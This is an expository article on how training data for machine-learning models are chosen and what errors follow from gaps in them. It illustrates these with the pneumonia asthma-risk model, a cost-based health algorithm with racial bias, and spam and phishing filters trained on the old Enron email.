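# Training-data selection and what machine learning models miss as a result

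## How training data are chosen and what a model cannot learn from them

Training-data selection is the process of deciding which examples a machine learning model learns from. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from these examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for instance, learns from old messages that people marked as spam, and a chatbot learns from an enormous quantity of text. Developers never get all the examples they want, because they can use only what they can pay for, what the law allows, and what their computers can store and their networks can transfer. Much of the missing data is harmless to leave out, such as extra copies of a cookie notice, but some of it would have changed the model's answers, and without it the model makes errors when people use it.

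Selecting training data is a fairly new problem, because for decades there were hardly any to select. GenLaw, a research initiative on generative AI and law, traces the change in its history of datasets. Early chatbots such as ELIZA (1966) followed handwritten rules. Researchers then built modest collections from literature, news and government documents, and skilled annotators marked the grammar of each sentence. In the 2010s researchers turned to scraping the web, or downloading pages automatically in bulk, because bigger datasets kept producing better models. MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits from the late 1990s, has 60,000 training images, few enough for one person to look at them all. LAION-5B, a 2022 collection of captioned pictures, has more than five billion. The makers of a dataset that large have to choose its contents by rule and never see most of them.

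### From source to dataset

Developers first choose whole sources, such as Wikipedia or the programming site GitHub, and later run automatic filters to remove individual items. The choice of sources alone has a large effect on what a model learns. According to GenLaw, a model trained on Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books whose newest titles date from the 1920s, would be much worse at recent facts than one trained on Wikipedia.

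Before using a source, developers have to ask whether they are allowed to. Anyone can copy a work in the public domain, such as a court opinion. Most web text is publicly available but not in the public domain. For example, anyone can read the fan fiction on the site Archive of Our Own, but its writers keep their copyright.

A program then collects the material. For web text, the program usually crawls the web, following links from page to page and saving what it finds. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes crawls that anyone may download, and many language-model datasets derive from them. Filters remove duplicates, broken pages and content that the developers do not want.

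For some purposes, people must also label the data that remain. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes how this was done for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its creators took nouns from a dictionary database, searched for them on image search engines and the photo site Flickr, and hired about 49,000 online workers from 167 countries to judge whether each picture showed what the noun named. According to Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, the way ImageNet's creators retrieved the pictures biased the workers' answers and made the workers worse at rejecting unsuitable pictures. Language models need no such labels in pretraining, their first and largest training stage, because they learn to predict the next word, which is already in the text.

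### How cost, law, storage and bandwidth decide

Ideally, developers would test each of these choices by training one model with a given source and another without it. GenLaw notes that testing every decision this way would take too much money and computing time, and that many decisions therefore get little validation. The best evidence of how people decide instead comes from *The social construction of datasets* (2024), for which Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators between July and September 2022.

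IKEA Assembly, a set of recordings of people putting furniture together, shows most clearly how cost affects the choice of data. Its makers wanted equal numbers of men and women, but they were short of time and money and did not want to discard the many recordings of men they already had. They kept all the recordings and released a dataset with more men than women.

Law can change the form of a dataset or prevent it from existing. The team behind C4, a cleaned text collection that Google researchers drew from Common Crawl in 2019, told Orr and Crawford that the company's lawyers would not let them publish the data but did allow instructions for rebuilding it from public sources. In 2006, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings for a public contest, with numbers in place of its subscribers' names. As *Datasets* recounts, two researchers matched some of those ratings to public reviews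 people had posted elsewhere under their own names. Lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry followed, and Netflix cancelled a second contest it had already announced. Such conditions favor the use of data that are easy to get and carry little legal risk, which the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski calls low-friction data.

A dataset can be hard to store even when there is enough space for it. One creator of YFCC, a very large set of Flickr pictures, recalled that the collection crashed several file systems. Supercomputers work best with a few large files, and YFCC consisted of millions of tiny ones. A group whose machines cannot handle a dataset has to repackage it, use only part of it, or choose another one.

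Bandwidth, the rate at which a connection carries data, comes up less often in the interviews. Orr and Crawford mention creators who ran into site restrictions when they tried to download their own datasets. They put Common Crawl's monthly release at 200 to 300 terabytes. At a steady gigabit per second, downloading one release takes 19 to 28 days, which is most of the month before the next release. Legal caution makes downloading harder still. Some creators had to publish links to pictures instead of the pictures themselves, so that people could still take their images down. Every user of such a dataset must fetch the files again from sites that may have deleted them or may refuse the request.

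All four pressures push creators toward shortcuts, such as the filter in C4. The team wanted to filter out pornography without having to define it. They used a public list of obscene words unchanged, saying that editing it would impose their own beliefs. One of them later called the result "very poor and boneheaded". An audit by Dodge and colleagues, cited by Orr and Crawford, found that the filter removed a disproportionate amount of health information for gay and transgender readers and of text in minority dialects of English. The team accepted the filter because they wanted a model that did well on standard tests, which contain little about sex.

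The interviews record the recollections of only 18 people. Most worked at universities or non-profits, and staff of private companies were reluctant to talk, so the interviews provide little evidence of how the largest developers choose data today. They are consistent with the attitude that Paullada and colleagues found in the wider literature, which one data scientist expressed as "if it is available to us, we ingest it".

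### Training as the reduction of average error

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that turn an input into an output. A modern system may have billions of them, and at the start they are more or less arbitrary. The training program feeds in some examples, measures how far the model's outputs lie from the recorded answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. It repeats this a great many times. In symbols, take examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), a model f with parameters θ, and a measure of error ℓ. Training searches for values of θ that make this average small:

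(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

A language model's task is typically to predict the next word, as Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) explain in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. The input x is a stretch of text, and the answer y is the token (a word or a piece of one) that follows. The error is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one in two, the error is about 0.69, and if it was one in a hundred, the error is about 4.6.

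Training minimises the average error over the recorded examples only. Each of the n examples has a weight of 1/n, so a small group in the data has little influence on the model. For example, TIMIT, a set of American speech recordings from the late 1980s, has 630 speakers, mostly employees of Texas Instruments. 70% were men, and 26 speakers, or 4.1%, were Black. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a speech recogniser gets 30% of words wrong for those 26 people and 5% wrong for everyone else. Cutting the 30% to 10% lowers the average error by about 0.83 percentage points, while cutting the 5% to 4% lowers it by about 0.96. If the model has room for only one of these improvements, training will favour the second, even though the first would give a larger improvement to the people with the higher error rate.

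The makers of TIMIT, a speech dataset, also recorded a few speakers with foreign accents or atypical speech but left them off the published disc, so a model trained on the disc learns nothing from those recordings. According to *Datasets*, it is unsurprising that early speech recognisers showed racial and demographic bias. That bias is plausibly linked to collections like TIMIT, but this is not a measured effect.

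### Two worlds with the same records

If a small group has little weight in the training data, developers can in principle fix this by collecting more examples of the group or counting each example several times. These methods cannot fix some other gaps in the data.

If a bakery makes 40 loaves every morning and sells out, its records will show 40 sales a day whether 40 people wanted a loaf or 70 did and 30 left without one. A model trained on these records to predict demand will predict 40 in both cases, which is 30 too low in the second. Ten more years of the same records would not help, because every entry would still be 40.

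Suppose that worlds A and B produce records with the same probability distribution. Any learning procedure that turns a sample of records into a model then has the same distribution of possible models in both worlds, so it gives any particular answer with the same probability in each. If the true answer differs between the worlds, the probability of being right in A and the probability of being right in B add up to at most one, so a procedure that always succeeds in A always fails in B. A larger sample brings the model closer to the shared distribution but does not help it distinguish the two worlds. Statisticians say in such a case that the data do not identify the answer.

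Learning procedures start with some assumptions. The baker's programmer could build in the assumption that a sold-out shelf means unmet demand, and the model would then do better in world B. But that improvement would come from the programmer's knowledge of shops. If the assumption is false, as it is in world A, the baker could not discover this from till records, however many there were.

The argument holds only if the two worlds produce the same distribution of records, and often they do not. Suppose the till also stores the time of each sale. In world B the last loaf sells at eleven in the morning, while in world A it sells shortly before closing. Nobody recorded the disappointed customers, but the sale times are evidence of them that a model can learn to use. Paullada and colleagues cite a medical case in which models meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on marks in the images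 that were specific to particular hospitals. Nobody had to supply the hospital separately, because it could be inferred from the image. Such inference may also mislead a model at a new hospital, since the marks carry no information about the patient's lungs. Language models can likewise infer facts that no document states from hints across many documents.

Faint traces take a lot of data to detect. If some recorded event occurs in 10% of cases in one world and 10.1% in the other, it takes roughly a million independent records to tell the two apart reliably. More data of the same kind will help, though slowly, unless there is no trace at all. Whether any realistic dataset is large enough depends on how faint the trace is, which is an empirical question that differs from case to case.

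### Missing records, missing variables and unscored effects

Omissions from training come in three kinds, and the bakery has an example of each.

Missing records are documents, people or events that never entered the training data. Examples include the 30 customers who went home without bread and the accented speakers whom TIMIT's makers left off the disc.

Missing variables are facts about the recorded cases that nobody wrote down. Suppose a bakery sold 40 loaves one Saturday, 25 of them to a wedding party. If the data include every sale but don't mention the wedding, a model trained on them may predict too many sales for other Saturdays. When an unrecorded fact influences both the inputs and the outcome, its effect is mixed into the model's estimates for the recorded variables, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

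Unscored effects are consequences of a model's output that its training signal does not count. Suppose the baker now lets a program choose the size of each morning's batch, and trains it to turn away as few customers as possible. The program will learn to choose batches that are far too large, because its score leaves out unsold bread, which costs the baker money and which the baker may even record carefully. A batch that wastes five loaves will score the same as one that wastes fifty, as long as no customer is turned away.

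Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. Missing records must be collected, for instance by counting people at the door. A missing variable requires a new column in an existing file. More data will not help with an unscored effect until the developers change what they reward. Real systems often have more than one kind of gap. C4's word filter removed records, and its developers' tests did not cover the removed material, so their scores did not reveal the loss.

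### What developers disclose about pretraining data

An outsider has to know what data a model was trained on to trace its errors to gaps in that data, and in 2026 developers mostly do not disclose this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on 100 points of disclosure. The average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before, and training data were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The drop may partly reflect changes to the index, which revised many of its criteria and added companies between the two editions, but several companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share.

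Developers who let others download their models do only somewhat better. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, checked 41 such releases against 24 of the index's criteria, all of them about pretraining. The average release met 8.9. Releases that gave substantial access to training code and data resources met 16.1 on average, and those that offered little beyond the model's parameters met 5.2. Developers adequately reported the size of the data for 37 of the 41 releases, and the languages it contained for two. The criteria are strict and give no credit for partial answers, so a release can score zero on a criterion despite disclosing some useful information.

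The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must cover public and private datasets, scraped sites, user data and machine-generated data, along with some processing steps such as the removal of illegal material. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed five published summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* and judged four of them adequate. They found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. By the end of that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary.

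Even a complete summary of the training data would list sources rather than individual documents. Researchers could audit C4's word filter because they could rebuild the dataset. When a closed chatbot gives a wrong answer about a book, the user can rarely find out whether the developer never had the book or filtered it out.

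## A hospital model that mistook good care for low risk

If a hospital treats one group of patients especially well and its files do not mention the treatment, a model trained on those files can wrongly predict that the group is at low risk. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s research project that tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The project's models estimated each patient's probability of dying. High-risk patients would go to hospital, and low-risk patients would take antibiotics at home, which costs less and is also safer for people who don't need a hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong and re-examines the project's data with newer methods.

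### The asthma rule

One method in the project produced readable if-then rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did so well that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017) adds in the lecture slides *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

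The dataset that Caruana and colleagues reanalysed has 46 features for each patient, including age, other diseases, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. None of them records the patient's treatment or how long the patient waited to see a doctor. The explanation for the asthma rule therefore comes from medical knowledge, and nobody could confirm it from those features alone.

The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of adjustable calculations. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a single weight. On another dataset they led by only about 0.02.

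The researchers nevertheless rejected the neural networks as too risky for patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as training without the asthma feature. They worried more about patterns they had not found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network could advise sending them home. The researchers could not tell what a network relied on by reading its parameters, and they had noticed the asthma problem only because a different method printed it as a rule. They chose logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it by hand.

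Their worry was probably justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained newer models on 9,847 of the 14,199 adults in one of the project's datasets and tested them on the rest. About 11% of the patients had died. The best model, a generalised additive model with interactions, draws a separate risk curve for each feature, adds a few terms for pairs of features, and sums them all into one score. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. The researchers could inspect each curve, and they found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not verified it. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications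 Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the old neural networks had also learned the chest-pain pattern and a similar one for heart disease. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule-based method had produced no rules about either.

### Omitted-variable bias

The asthma rule is a case of omitted-variable bias, and a short derivation shows how large such a bias will be. Suppose an outcome y depends on a recorded variable x and an unrecorded variable z:

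y = α + βx + γz + ε

Here ε is chance variation unrelated to x and z. A program that has only x and y fits a straight line to them. As the number of records grows, the slope of that line tends to the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Substituting the equation for y gives

Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = β + γ · Cov(x, z) / Var(x) = β + γδ

where δ is the slope of z on x, or how much z tends to rise when x rises by one. The program should have found β, so its error is γδ. The error disappears if z has no effect on the outcome (γ = 0) or if z is unrelated to x (δ = 0).

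In an invented example, pneumonia patients have a base risk of death of 16%. Asthma adds 8 percentage points, and intensive care removes 14. All asthmatics receive intensive care, and so do 20% of the other patients, whom the hospital picks at random.

| | With intensive care | Without it | Average in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 10% | 24% (no such patients) | 10% |
| No asthma | 2% | 16% | 13.2% |

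Suppose a model is trained on data that record asthma but not intensive care. In those data, 10% of asthmatics die and 13.2% of everyone else, a difference of −3.2 points. The formula gives the same difference, because asthmatics are 80 points more likely to receive intensive care, so δ is 0.8 and the slope is 8 − 14 × 0.8 = −3.2 points. The model therefore predicts that asthma lowers the risk of death by 3.2 points, when it actually raises the risk by 8. If a hospital then sends asthmatics home because of this prediction, 24% of them will die.

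A larger dataset would only make the −3.2 estimate more precise. The estimate also depends on how the hospitals that supplied the records treated their patients. If they had given intensive care to half of the other patients instead of a fifth, with no change in the disease or the treatment, δ would be 0.5 and the slope would be +1 point. The sign would then be right, but the effect would still be far too small.

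### Why the predictions stay accurate until someone acts on them

The 10% in this example correctly predicts the death rate among asthmatics who keep receiving the care that hospitals have been giving them. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs to know the risk if the patient goes home, which is 24%. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) writes that the pneumonia model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer forecasts outcomes under existing care, which a doctor's decisions can change.

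Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. Developers usually hold back some of the records, as Caruana and colleagues did with 4,352 patients, and check the model's predictions against them. But those patients received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data. For the asthmatics in the example, a model that predicts 24%, the number the doctor needs, even scores worse than one that predicts 10%. Under the logarithmic measure also used for language models, their average errors are about 0.39 and about 0.33.

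The predictions fail once the hospital follows them. Of every 1,000 asthmatics it sends home, 240 die instead of the predicted 100. Retraining on the new records would raise the predicted risk for asthmatics, and the hospital would start admitting them again. Their death rate would fall, and the next retraining could make the model underestimate their risk again.

Sometimes acting on a wrong prediction makes it look right. Suppose a model predicts that patients with some condition will die whatever doctors do, so doctors stop treating them. Most of them die, and the model appears accurate, even if treatment would have saved many. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) name this problem in the title of their paper, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Checking a model's accuracy after a hospital adopts it is therefore not enough to show that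 it helps patients.

People can edit a faulty pattern by hand once they know about it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that removes asthma's effect on the risk the pneumonia model predicts. The paper calls this edit conservative because asthmatics arguably should get a higher risk than other patients. If one patient in ten has asthma in the invented example, the average risk in the records is about 12.9%, so giving asthmatics that figure would still understate their risk at home by almost half. A doctor has to supply a number from outside the data to set the weight correctly.

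### Spending as a stand-in for health need

The models in the pneumonia project predicted death, which was the outcome that mattered. Developers often choose a different outcome because the data is easier to get. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems use to find patients for care management, which offers extra help from nurses and additional appointments. Health systems want to give this help to the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicts how much each patient's care will cost in the coming year. Insurers already keep cost data in their claims files, while need is harder to measure because there is no single way to score a person's health.

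Researchers can rarely examine the workings of a commercial program, but this team had its inputs, scores and training target, along with the patients' later health records. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for care management if they scored in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

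The program predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker at the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse anaemia. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

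The disparity arises because spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Every patient in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust doctors less and that doctors can be biased against them. The program did not use race as an input, but that could not prevent the disparity, which was already in the costs the program learned to predict.

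The team trained three new models on the same kind of inputs, changing only the outcome each one predicted, to see how much that choice mattered. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
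| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting health instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group, while the group's share of all costs fell by about a quarter. Doctors, who made most of the final enrolment decisions, corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled the same number at each score level but picked them at random.

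The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the team and the manufacturer changed the target to an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change on existing records, and the improved program was still a plan when the study appeared. The new target may still understate how ill Black patients are, because a chronic condition enters the files only when a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits.

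More recent work confirms that what a model is trained to predict affects the disparity, but it gives little evidence about the programs hospitals use today. Privacy law kept Obermeyer and colleagues from publishing the patient records, so they released an artificial dataset with similar statistics. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) used it to compare two otherwise identical models, one trained to predict cost and the other to predict the number of chronic conditions. Predicting conditions instead of cost reduced the disparity by 0.47 conditions (uncertainty interval 0.35 to 0.58). The paper cautions that its findings describe the artificial data, not the original patients.

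Developers could also catch such an error early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a tool called AEquity on the choice between predicting cost and predicting health. According to the study, the tool could identify the less biased target using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

At least one very large system is still based on spending. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, uses a regression on diagnoses, age and sex to adjust what it pays private health plans for each member. Spending is a more natural target for setting payments, but if a group has received too little care, its low spending can lead to low payments for its future care. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, also from 2025, evaluates two corrections. One constrains the regression so that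 payments for minority groups meet a fairer target, and the other adjusts the results afterwards.

### Would recording more variables help?

The pneumonia model might have avoided its error if the hospitals had recorded the treatment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argues that a model retrained with the missing feature would probably show that asthma raises the risk. The invented example supports this. Among patients in intensive care, 10% of asthmatics die and 2% of the others, so a model given data on who received intensive care would find the correct difference of 8 percentage points.

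But the doctor needs the risk for an asthmatic at home, and the records contain no such patient. A model that adds up the effects will give 24%, because it assumes that intensive care helps asthmatics as much as it helps everyone else. If intensive care helps them more, and lowers their risk from 40% to 10%, the right answer is 40%. The records would be identical in both cases, as with the bakery's two worlds, so nothing in them would show which answer is right.

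Data on asthmatics who stayed out of intensive care would help, but only if those patients resembled the rest. Suppose doctors had kept 50 of 1,000 asthmatics out because they looked the least ill. Perhaps 5 of them (10%) would die, whereas 12 of 50 typical asthmatics would have died without intensive care. The model would then also need data on how ill each patient looked to the doctor, which hospitals seldom record in a usable form.

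Even a variable in the file may contain little information. In the pneumonia data, heart rate is recorded as zero for 91% of patients, meaning that staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal. The file has no heart rates between 40 and 120, the range that includes almost all healthy adults. Patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, which suggested to Caruana and colleagues that doctors tend not to order the test for people who appear healthy. Like the hospital marks in the chest X-rays, this sign of a doctor's judgment would mislead the model elsewhere, such as in a hospital that tests everyone.

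The spending program already had diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, and its scores matched later spending in both groups. More inputs would have made it better at predicting spending, which was the wrong quantity to predict. The hospital's files already contained better measures of health, and the disparity shrank when the developers included one in the target.

Modellers need to know how their data were produced to choose which variables to record and which of them to predict. In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus therefore advise modellers to draw on experiments and expert knowledge as well as the data. The direct experiment here would be to send home some randomly chosen asthmatics with pneumonia and count how many die. But Caruana and colleagues note that changing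 or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

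## E-mail and abuse-image filters trained on what may lawfully be held

An e-mail filter learns to separate unwanted messages from ordinary ones, so it needs examples of both. Unwanted messages are easy to collect, because anyone can open an e-mail account and wait for them. Ordinary messages are private, and few people will give theirs to strangers, so researchers often cannot get them. For more than twenty years, researchers have therefore kept using the mail of about 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

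Some of these filters screen for spam, which is unsolicited bulk mail, mostly advertising. Others screen for phishing, in which the sender pretends to be a trusted person or company in order to steal passwords or money.

### How Enron's mail became research data

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) collected Enron's internal email while investigating abuses in the western American energy market. It published the messages on 26 March 2003, according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*, a page of community documentation. *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* (Berry, Browne and Signer, 2007) puts the original release at 1.5 million messages. FERC removed some of them when employees asked, but a lot of personal information remained, according to *Still on Dial-Up* (2025) by EDRM, a group that works on electronic evidence. EDRM later withdrew two of its own editions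 of the email for that reason.

The Enron e-mail files were hard to use at first. According to Levendowski's *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), the MIT professor Leslie Kaelbling bought them from a government contractor for $10,000. Staff at the research institute SRI repaired damaged data, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University distributed the result. In *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, Klimt and Yang counted 619,446 messages from 158 users in the raw collection. They then removed folders that software had created and people did not seem to use. Cohen's improved version has 517,431 messages, mostly from senior managers.

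The version of the Enron e-mails that Academic Torrents offers as *Enron Email Dataset* has no attachments. It is a single compressed file of 443 megabytes, which anyone can download in minutes. FERC's own database takes up more than 100 gigabytes and comes in a format made for legal review, according to EnronData's *FERC Enron Email Dataset*. Sources disagree about whether that database includes attachments. EDRM writes that FERC removed them all in 2003, while EnronData describes a website for browsing the mail with its attachments. Most researchers used the smaller file, so they had only text.

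The Enron mail also had no labels to separate spam from wanted messages. In *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* (2006), Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras combined legitimate mail from six Enron employees with spam from other collections. The dataset was convenient, but a filter could score well on it while learning little about spam. If the legitimate messages mention gas contracts and colleagues in Houston and the spam does not, the filter can get a very high score just by recognising Enron mail. That score would be almost useless for predicting how well the filter would work on another company's mail.

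### Why developers choose low-friction data

The Enron mail is Levendowski's main example of low-friction data. Copyright protects at least some of the messages, and getting permission from every author would be very hard. But the authors are very unlikely to sue, and by 2018 nobody had brought a copyright case over training on their mail. A developer who needs real e-mail can download the Enron messages for free and expect no legal trouble.

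Levendowski objects that developers choose such data even when the bias is visible. Enron's employees were not representative of e-mail users in geography, income, race or gender, and their company was under investigation for fraud. She accepts that the mail is well suited to training spam filters and programs that sort messages into folders. The messages are also quite varied. *SOK*, a survey of phishing research by Das, Baki and colleagues (2019), compared the wording of 156,070 sent messages and found that 97% of them scored below 10% for similarity. But they all come from one Texas energy company, so a filter trained on them has no examples of mail from a school or a German hospital.

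Legal risk also favours companies that already have data. Levendowski describes how Facebook trains its systems on what its users write and upload, while IBM buys data through acquisitions and partnerships, one of which cost $50 million. A newcomer has neither option, so even if it wants to build a less biased product than Facebook's, it may have to start with low-friction data, which are biased too. Her remedy is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that courts have since begun to apply to AI training.

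For e-mail, though, copyright is probably a smaller obstacle than privacy. Even if a court ruled that training on any e-mail was fair use, most people would still refuse to publish their inboxes. Das and colleagues add that companies are reluctant to share the attacks they receive for fear of damaging their reputations. The survey recommends more recent mail from the WikiLeaks website, including messages stolen from Sony and the surveillance company Hacking Team. Levendowski had raised ethical doubts about using stolen mail a year earlier. Her example was the company Zero, which trained an e-mail assistant, known internally as "Hillary", on the hacked messages of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign.

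### Old messages and missing fields

Das and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on detecting phishing e-mail and eight on spear phishing, which targets a particular person or organisation. Most of the papers appeared between 2010 and 2017. Almost 70% used old datasets, and 26 used mail that was at least four years old. Sixteen used SpamAssassin, a public collection from the early 2000s, and four took legitimate mail from Enron, another public collection from that period.

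A later review, *E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Pizzi and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. Of the 100 papers it examined, the vast majority relied on the same eight collections, including Enron. In seven of the eight, most of the mail dates from before 2010. The reviewers could not count how often researchers had used each collection, because the papers gave the same data different names. One paper used a Kaggle dataset with no listed source, and only a user's comment on the site revealed that the messages came from Enron.

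Old mail is a particular problem as training data for spam filters because spammers change their messages to get past the filters. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) describes how early filters learned to treat words such as "free" as suspicious. Spammers began writing "f-r-e-e", or put invisible code in the middle of the word, and moved on to other tricks when developers retrained the filters. They also padded messages with innocent words. A filter trained only on mail from 2001 has no examples of tricks that came later.

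The old collections also lack information about the messages they do contain. An e-mail has a body, which the recipient reads, and a header, which lists the sender, the reply address and the servers that handled the message. A filter can use the header to detect that a message from "Amazon" directs replies to an Outlook address. Many Enron messages have only part of their headers, and some of the addresses are masked. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, report that some older collections also lack full web links, attachment names and the domains of senders. These missing variables matter because a fake password reminder can have exactly the same text as a real one and differ only in its link. Without the link, a filter cannot tell them apart, however many reminders it was trained on.

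Toth and colleagues tested how much such fields help. They started with 3,300 real messages, 300 from volunteers' inboxes and the rest from public collections. A language model rewrote each message six times, bringing the total to 23,100. Two other language models then sorted all of them into phishing, spam and valid mail, once using only the subject and body and once with the sender, links and attachment names added.

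The added fields helped both models detect phishing. Qwen-2.5-72B misclassified 882 phishing messages as valid mail, down from 1,190, and Gemini-3.1-Pro misclassified 13, down from 33. Gemini also flagged fewer valid messages as phishing, 215, down from 398. But both models got worse at detecting spam, and Qwen's detection rate fell from 25% to 19%.

The improvement on phishing is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the public messages lacked these fields, so the researchers had a language model invent them. Their rules allowed only deceptive or made-up domains in rewritten phishing messages but allowed real company domains in valid ones, so the invented fields partly revealed which messages were phishing. Real links and sender addresses may help less, or may help more because attackers make mistakes that a language model would not invent.

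### How detectors trained on old mail perform on other mail

Pajola and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much old training data weakens detectors. They took eight datasets from earlier research, including two versions of Enron, and trained six kinds of detector on each. Five were older methods that work from word counts, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The sixth was DistilBERT, a small language model. They trained each detector on 70% of a dataset, tested it on the remaining 30% and on the other datasets, and repeated this five times with different random splits.

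They reported the results as F1 scores. If P is the share of flagged messages that really are phishing, and R is the share of phishing messages that the detector flags, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows how three detectors trained on one version of Enron scored on mail from the same dataset and from three others. A perfect score is 1. CEAS is a collection from 2008, and Ling-Spam is another old public collection.

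| Detector trained on Enron | Enron | CEAS | SpamAssassin | Ling-Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| DistilBERT | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

All three detectors look nearly perfect when tested only on Enron, as most earlier studies would have done, but they do much worse on the other collections. They also scored 0.96 or more on the second version of Enron, but that is hardly a separate test because both versions draw on the same company's mail.

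Combining datasets helped. The researchers trained each detector on seven datasets and tested it on the eighth, and the best of the older methods scored between 0.89 and 0.98. These scores are probably too high, because when one version of Enron or Ling-Spam was the test set, the other version was still in the training data.

The researchers then tested the detectors on new mail. They could not publish real inboxes, so they had the language model GPT-4o-mini invent companies in four countries, their employees, and messages those employees might receive. The dataset, E-PhishLLM, has 16,616 messages in English, Italian and German, half of them phishing. The tests used the 11,502 English messages. Detectors trained on a single old dataset scored between 0 and 0.73, and training on all eight raised the best score only to 0.75.

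Even 0.75 is a poor score on this mail. A rule that flags every message catches all the phishing, so its R is 1 and its P is the share of phishing in the dataset. Here that share is about 52%, which gives the rule an F1 of 0.69. Some of the detectors may have been doing little more than flagging every message. Chataut, a 2024 collection in which 80% of the messages are phishing, was the training set that gave the highest scores overall. Detectors trained on it scored 0.69 to 0.71 on the new mail. They typically scored about 0.72 on CEAS, 0.64 on Enron and 0.45 on SpamAssassin, the same as flagging every message would.

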